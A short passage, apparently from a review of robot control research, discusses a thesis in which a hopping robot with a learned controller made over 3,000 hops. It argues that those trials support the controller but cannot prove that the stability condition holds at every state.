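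The longest hardware run is in Jimenez Rodriguez's thesis, where a hopping robot made more than 3,000 hops over stairs, ramps and narrow bridges and recovered from disturbances. A network uses the state of the parts without motors to choose how the parts with motors move. The theory proves that the whole robot is stable if this choice defines a stable invariant set. The hops are strong evidence that the controller works, but they don't show that this condition holds at every state. Even if all 3,000 had been independent and successful, they would only show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below about 0.1% per hop.
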